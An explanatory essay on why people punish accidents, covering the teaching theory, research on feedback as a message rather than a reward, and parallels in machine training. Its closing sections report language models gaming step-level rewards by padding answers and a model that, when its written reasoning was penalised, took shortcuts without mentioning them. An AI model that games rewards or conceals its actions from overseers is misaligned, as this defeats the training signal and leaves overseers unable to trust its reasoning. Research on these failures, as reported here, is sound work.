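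But compensation can't explain all the evidence on accidents. In the 2015 dice game, Responders didn't receive the money they took from the Roller, and in Liddell and Kruschke's game, punishers had to pay to impose fines. Nobody recovered a loss in either game, yet accidental results still affected punishment. Researchers could compare the two explanations directly by compensating the victim in full and then varying whether the offender could learn. If people still wanted to punish, and wanted it more when the offender could learn, that would support the teaching explanation.

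### Did intentions matter from the start?

The teaching theory best explains a punisher who can ignore intentions. Gibson, in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment* (2026), argues that judgments of responsibility took intentions into account from the beginning. Gibson reasons that human ancestors could already read each other's intentions before they had moral judgments, and that doing so would have helped them choose good partners, so they probably used this ability when they began to judge responsibility.

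Gibson criticizes the accounts of Matteo Mameli and Marcelo Fischborn, which focus on partner control. A story about two early hunters illustrates Fischborn's view. Ha climbs a tree and cuts down a beehive while Lok waits below to catch it in an animal hide. Lok gets scared and jumps aside, and they lose the honey. On Fischborn's account, Ha needs only to notice that Lok failed in his role and feel an urge to punish him. Lok does better next time, and Ha gets more honey.

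The same story shows where Gibson's argument against Cushman is weaker. Whether Lok was frightened or wanted the honey to spill matters a lot when Ha decides whether to hunt with him again, but a scolding has to teach Lok to stand still in either case. If choosing partners and punishing them depend on separate processes, intentions could have mattered early for partner choice and late for punishment. The finding that children use intent to choose partners at a younger age than they use it to punish fits this better than a single judgment that was sensitive to intent from the start. *Cost and Normativity in Punishment and Partner Rejection* (Szanton, Martin and colleagues, 2024) also treats the two responses as having distinct cognitive, social and developmental features.

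Gibson's broader point still has force, because modern punishers care a great deal about intentions, as Cushman's 2008 experiment showed. A teacher has some reason to care about them, since someone who gains from harming you may need a stronger penalty than someone who harms you by accident. Another reason, Kupfer argues, is that punishing can provoke retaliation, so people should examine someone's state of mind more strictly before they blame or punish than before they praise. On that view, punishers should pay more attention to intent when the offender can retaliate. The teaching theory gives no clear reason to expect this.

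The difficulty of reading intentions could instead favor ignoring them. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models a flexible norm, under which people trust those who appear to have failed to contribute because of hardship, and a rigid norm, under which they don't. When people are patient and selfishness is hard to disguise as hardship, only the flexible norm can last. As people become less patient and selfishness becomes easier to disguise, the flexible norm collapses, and cooperation survives only under the rigid one. The model concerns whom to trust, so it doesn't directly explain punishment, but it gives a reason for ignoring even honest excuses when false ones are easy to make.

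### From explanation to justification

None of these functions makes retribution right. In the thief-and-victim game, a taste for retaliation spreads because it benefits the victims who have it, and it would spread whether or not thieves deserved to suffer. The evolutionary benefit to punishers is therefore no reason for a judge to think that a particular defendant deserves a longer sentence.

Walker Wilson goes further and argues that retribution is an artefact of human evolution that now leads to harmful policies, so it should no longer count as a legitimate goal of punishment. The evolutionary claim weakens any defence of retribution that relies on the feeling that offenders deserve to suffer, because the feeling is poor evidence if people would have it even when no offender deserved to suffer. But a retributivist who has another argument that offenders deserve to suffer can accept the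 evolutionary claim. The same objection also applies to intuitions that reformers like. If Gibson is right, the feeling that intentions matter also spread because it was useful, and few people would give it up for that reason.

Whether a penalty does any good is a separate and partly empirical question. A rigid rule may be useful if offenders would otherwise learn to hold out until the authorities gave up. That effect would justify keeping the rule even if the people who enforce it think only about what offenders deserve. It would not justify punishing accidents, because a court, unlike an angry victim, can often spend months finding out what someone knew and intended.

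So Cushman was consistent when he suggested in 2009, in the Harvard Gazette's *What really matters*, both that punishing accidents might be adaptive and that "it might be fairer to focus on intent".

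## Feedback as reward or as message, for people and for machines

The teaching theory requires partners who learn from punishment, which they could do in at least two ways. A girl whose father scolds her for hoarding her toys may start sharing because she dislikes the scolding, or because she takes it as information that sharing is the better thing to do. She behaves the same way in both cases while her father is watching. Once he leaves the room, she has no reason to go on sharing if she only wanted to avoid a scolding.

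*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), which Cushman co-wrote, uses the distinction between reward and value from reinforcement learning. Reward is how good or bad an experience is in itself, and value is the future reward that an action leads to. Eating honey is rewarding, and opening the jar has value because it leads to honey. Psychologists have often assumed that praise and scolding work as experiences that are good or bad in themselves, like honey and bee stings. Ho and colleagues argue that they work better as a teacher's comment on the value of what the learner just did.

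A learner can get more out of feedback by treating it as a message than as a reward. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside a counter with a knife on it. If he asks himself why, he can work out that the counter and the knife are off limits too. He also has no reason to forget the lesson when the scolding stops, since her silence doesn't mean that he may now climb.

The evidence that children learn this way is mostly indirect. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which children earned stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked, and were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended. A desire for the rewards alone can't easily explain this, but stickers worked as well as praise, so the children needn't have read any message into the rewards. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* reports that adults picked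 up a teacher's dislike of getting more than other people. A model that learned the structure of the teacher's preferences fitted the adults' behaviour better than simple reinforcement learning did. However, the adults learned by observing and carrying out those preferences, not from punishment.

If feedback works as a message, that would also explain why other animals rarely teach their young by reward and punishment. There is little good evidence that they do, although meerkats teach in another way, by giving their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on. Ho and colleagues suggest that animals are too poor at working out what another animal means. If so, human ancestors had to be able to read intentions before punishment could teach them much.

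### Training a virtual dog

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people who give feedback expect the learner to maximise it or to interpret it. They asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles.

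Ho and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner chooses the move with the highest total of present and future feedback:

*Q* = *f*₀ + *γf*₁ + *γ*²*f*₂ + …

Here *f*₀ is the feedback for the move itself, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the feedback for the best moves after it, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later feedback count for less.

An action-signalling learner instead treats feedback as evidence about which move the teacher wants on each tile. There are 2,592 ways to assign one move to every tile outside the house. In one version, the learner starts with all of them equally likely. If the teacher praises a step up from the first tile, the learner raises the probability of every assignment that includes that step and lowers the probability of the rest. It never tries to collect praise, so further praise for the same step only makes it more certain that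 the teacher wants that step.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A teacher gives a dog +1 for each step towards the house, including the step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. At the door, the dog can go in, earn 1 and finish. Or it can step back and then forward again, which earns 0.5 and returns it to the door, where it can repeat this positive reward cycle forever. If the dog values later rewards as much as immediate ones and has no time limit, even a huge bonus for going in won't help, because the dog can always earn more by repeating the cycle first.

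A dog that gives less weight to future rewards (a lower *γ*) may behave better. With *γ* = 0.9, looping for ever is worth (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.1, which is still more than the 1 for going in. Below a *γ* of about 0.82, going in is worth more. The teacher could also fix the problem by making the penalty for a step back larger than 1. An action-signalling dog needs neither change, because it takes +1 to mean "right" and −0.5 to mean "wrong".

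In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs make one move apiece and gave feedback on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of them created at least one positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues relied partly on the participants' own views of what a dog would tolerate, such as whether it would prefer two scoldings and two words of praise to nothing. The type of feedback made little difference in a follow-up, where 36 of 40 people created a cycle with only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did with only praise and scolding.

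Other participants trained a single dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. At the end, it walked a six-step loop along part of the path and back through the garden.

| What people trained | People | Average net feedback for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dogs, one move each | 39 | +1.20 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 |

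The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People gave less praise as the dog mastered the task, though they still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

In three more experiments, each with 180 people, the learners actually responded to feedback. Two used dogs, and the third used a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting action-signalling learners to the end. Reward-maximising learners often turned back to collect more praise, and people didn't cut the rewards that kept these learners turning back. In simulations, a teacher who punished backward steps and gave a large reward only at the house could train every kind of learner.

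These results show clearly that people's feedback works better for a learner who interprets it than for one who maximises it. They are weaker evidence that people intend their feedback as a message. Only 15 of the 39 people in the first experiment rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as predicted. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. People may also fail to foresee the loops. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create them by mistake.

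### Punishments that do not hurt

A more direct test removes the pain and keeps the message. Sarin and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval. In some situations, people even preferred the harmless kind. They also expected an offender to learn more when the punishment's meaning was clearer. These findings concern people's expectations and do not show that harmless punishments teach offenders equally well.

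If they do, the teaching theory has a new problem, because retributive punishers want the offender to suffer, and suffering would be unnecessary if a clear message were enough. One possible answer is that pain makes the message harder to ignore or shows that the punisher is serious. Ho and colleagues also point out that a punishment can signal "wrong" partly because it is unpleasant. People would probably find it very odd, for example, to use electric shocks as praise.

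The evidence still allows for reinforcement, but it changes what the theory should say about accidents. A person who only feels the sting of a penalty may not know which of his recent actions caused it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner described pigeons that repeated useless movements because food had happened to arrive after them. But someone who asks why his friend is angry can often identify the mistake after a single scolding, even if he meant no harm.

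Teachers seem to adjust their feedback to what they think a learner has understood. In an experiment by Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, 243 people helped a partner find one valuable object among 64. The objects differed in six features, such as shape and colour, and the teachers could only rate each choice from "very bad" to "very good". The partner was a computer program. It first got the shape right, then the shape and the colour. Its fourth choice always had two features right, but which two depended on the condition:

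| Correct features in the fourth choice | Average rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Shape and a new feature | −0.27 |
| Colour and a new feature | −0.93 |
| Two new features | −1.32 |

All three choices were worth the same number of points and equally close to the target. If teachers had passed on only the object's value or its distance from the target, they would have rated all three the same. The choice with two new correct features gave the partner the most new information, yet it got the worst rating. Sarin and Cushman think that teachers first want to establish common ground, and so reward a learner for keeping what they have already agreed on. Alternatively, teachers may dislike seeing progress lost, since the partner who found two new features had dropped both old ones. Either way, teachers were responding to the history of the lesson and not just to the latest choice.

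### When the message is about the punisher

People learn something from a penalty about the person who imposes it as well as about the offence. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a model of how onlookers work out both at once. It assumes that an onlooker imagines the authority weighing what the authority gains or loses by punishing, how much the punishment hurts the offender, and whether it is in proportion to the wrong. The onlooker then reasons backwards from the punishment. Faced with a harsh penalty, she must conclude that the act was serious if she is sure that the authority is fair, or that the authority is unfair if she is sure that the act was harmless.

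Radkani and colleagues tested the model with stories about imaginary societies, so that participants would have no opinions about the offence. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Punishment convinced people that daxing was wrong mainly when they didn't already have a view of it and believed that Paji cared about justice. With settings chosen to fit the first study of 358 people, the model also predicted how beliefs changed in two further studies with 896 people. The correlations ranged from 0.65 for the authority's selfishness to 0.90 for its bias.

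The model explains why punishment can backfire. In a fourth study, people read about a harsh punishment for daxing on each of four successive days. Some began believing that daxing was wrong and others that the authority was just, and these two groups largely agreed by the end. But people who began believing that daxing was harmless remained about two points away, on a seven-point scale, from those who thought it wrong. The two sides also came to disagree about the authority's motives, though neither had started with a view on them. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises punishers to keep the penalty proportional and show that they care about the offender, because the punishment may otherwise look like "evidence that you're a bully".

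People seem to anticipate such judgments when they decide whether to punish. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, discuss an experiment in which a small payment for punishing made people less willing to do it. Their model reproduces this result by assuming that punishers don't want to look selfish. They chose the model's settings by hand, so it shows that this explanation is possible, not that it is the best one.

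Punishment is at particular risk of backfiring when the harm was an accident. Someone who meant no harm probably thinks he did nothing very wrong, so a heavy penalty may only convince him that the punisher is unfair. A victim who punishes also has a personal stake, which makes it harder for her to look impartial. Radkani and colleagues studied onlookers and did not test accidents, so this is an extrapolation from their model. If it is right, punishing an accident should teach best when the penalty is mild and the lesson is plainly "be more careful". Punishing accidents less than deliberate harm, as people usually do, would then make sense as a way to teach.

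### Machines that learn from people

Cushman and his co-authors discuss machines only briefly, mostly to explain why early attempts to train them with praise and punishment disappointed researchers. The programs often forgot what they had learned or picked up habits that their trainers didn't notice. In the 2017 paper, Ho and colleagues blame these problems on positive reward cycles and on people's tendency to stop giving feedback once a learner succeeds. A program that maximises praise then gradually abandons the behaviour that used to earn it.

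A program that optimizes only for the next piece of feedback avoids the loops, but it can't use the feedback to plan ahead. Ho and colleagues prefer programs that infer what the teacher wants. In 2019, they called this a promising direction because it suits the way people naturally teach, although none of their participants believed they were training a robot or an AI system.

James MacGlashan, Mark Ho, Michael Littman and others, not including Cushman, took a related approach in a 2017 paper, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They argued that people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. Someone might praise a dog for staying on the path if it usually runs into the flowers, but say nothing when a well-trained dog does the same. This comparison corresponds to what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage, which is the value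 of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour from the same position. Their algorithm uses each piece of feedback to make an action more or less likely, rather than adding it up as reward. Praise can then fade as the learner improves, and the learner will still keep what it has learned. This fits the falling rewards in the dog experiments.

Designers who want to keep a reward-maximising learner can remove the loops mathematically. They assign every position a number called its potential, and reward each move by the change in potential. In the invented example, the potential could be the number of steps the dog has covered along the path. A step forward then earns +1 and a step back −1, so any route that returns to its starting point earns exactly zero. For a learner that discounts the future, the extra reward for moving from position *s* to position *s*′ is

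*F* = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *Φ* is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best. The designer still has to reward the real goal, in this case entering the house. Ho and colleagues note that a computer can easily give feedback in this form, but that a person would find the calculations too demanding during a lesson.

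Developers of language models face a similar choice between rewarding each step of an answer and rewarding only the final result, though neither of the two papers by Ho and colleagues considers these models. Jiaxuan Gao and co-authors found in 2024 that a language model could earn high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, much like a dog pacing up and down the path. One of their remedies was to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that repetition no longer earned extra reward. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1-Zero model mainly by checking final answers. It avoided learned judges of individual steps, partly because a model can learn to exploit them. Rewarding only the result removes the incentive to pad an answer with steps, but it gives the learner no direct information about which step went wrong.

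Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A learner that understood the penalty as "don't take shortcuts" would have taken fewer of them, whereas one that only avoided the penalty could stop writing about them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Parents who punish a child for owning up to something similarly risk teaching the child to hide it.

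The comparison between evolved punishers and the designers of machines is limited because only the designers can choose how the learner works. Natural selection could shape how people punish, but a punisher had to punish in a way that suited the partners she had, even if they misread her or held out until she gave up. A designer can replace a learner that maximises praise with one that interprets it, or change the reward and restart training. She can also often check what the learner chose, so she has less reason to penalise it for bad luck. And since she decides when training ends, she doesn't need a taste for retribution to keep her punishing until the learner changes.
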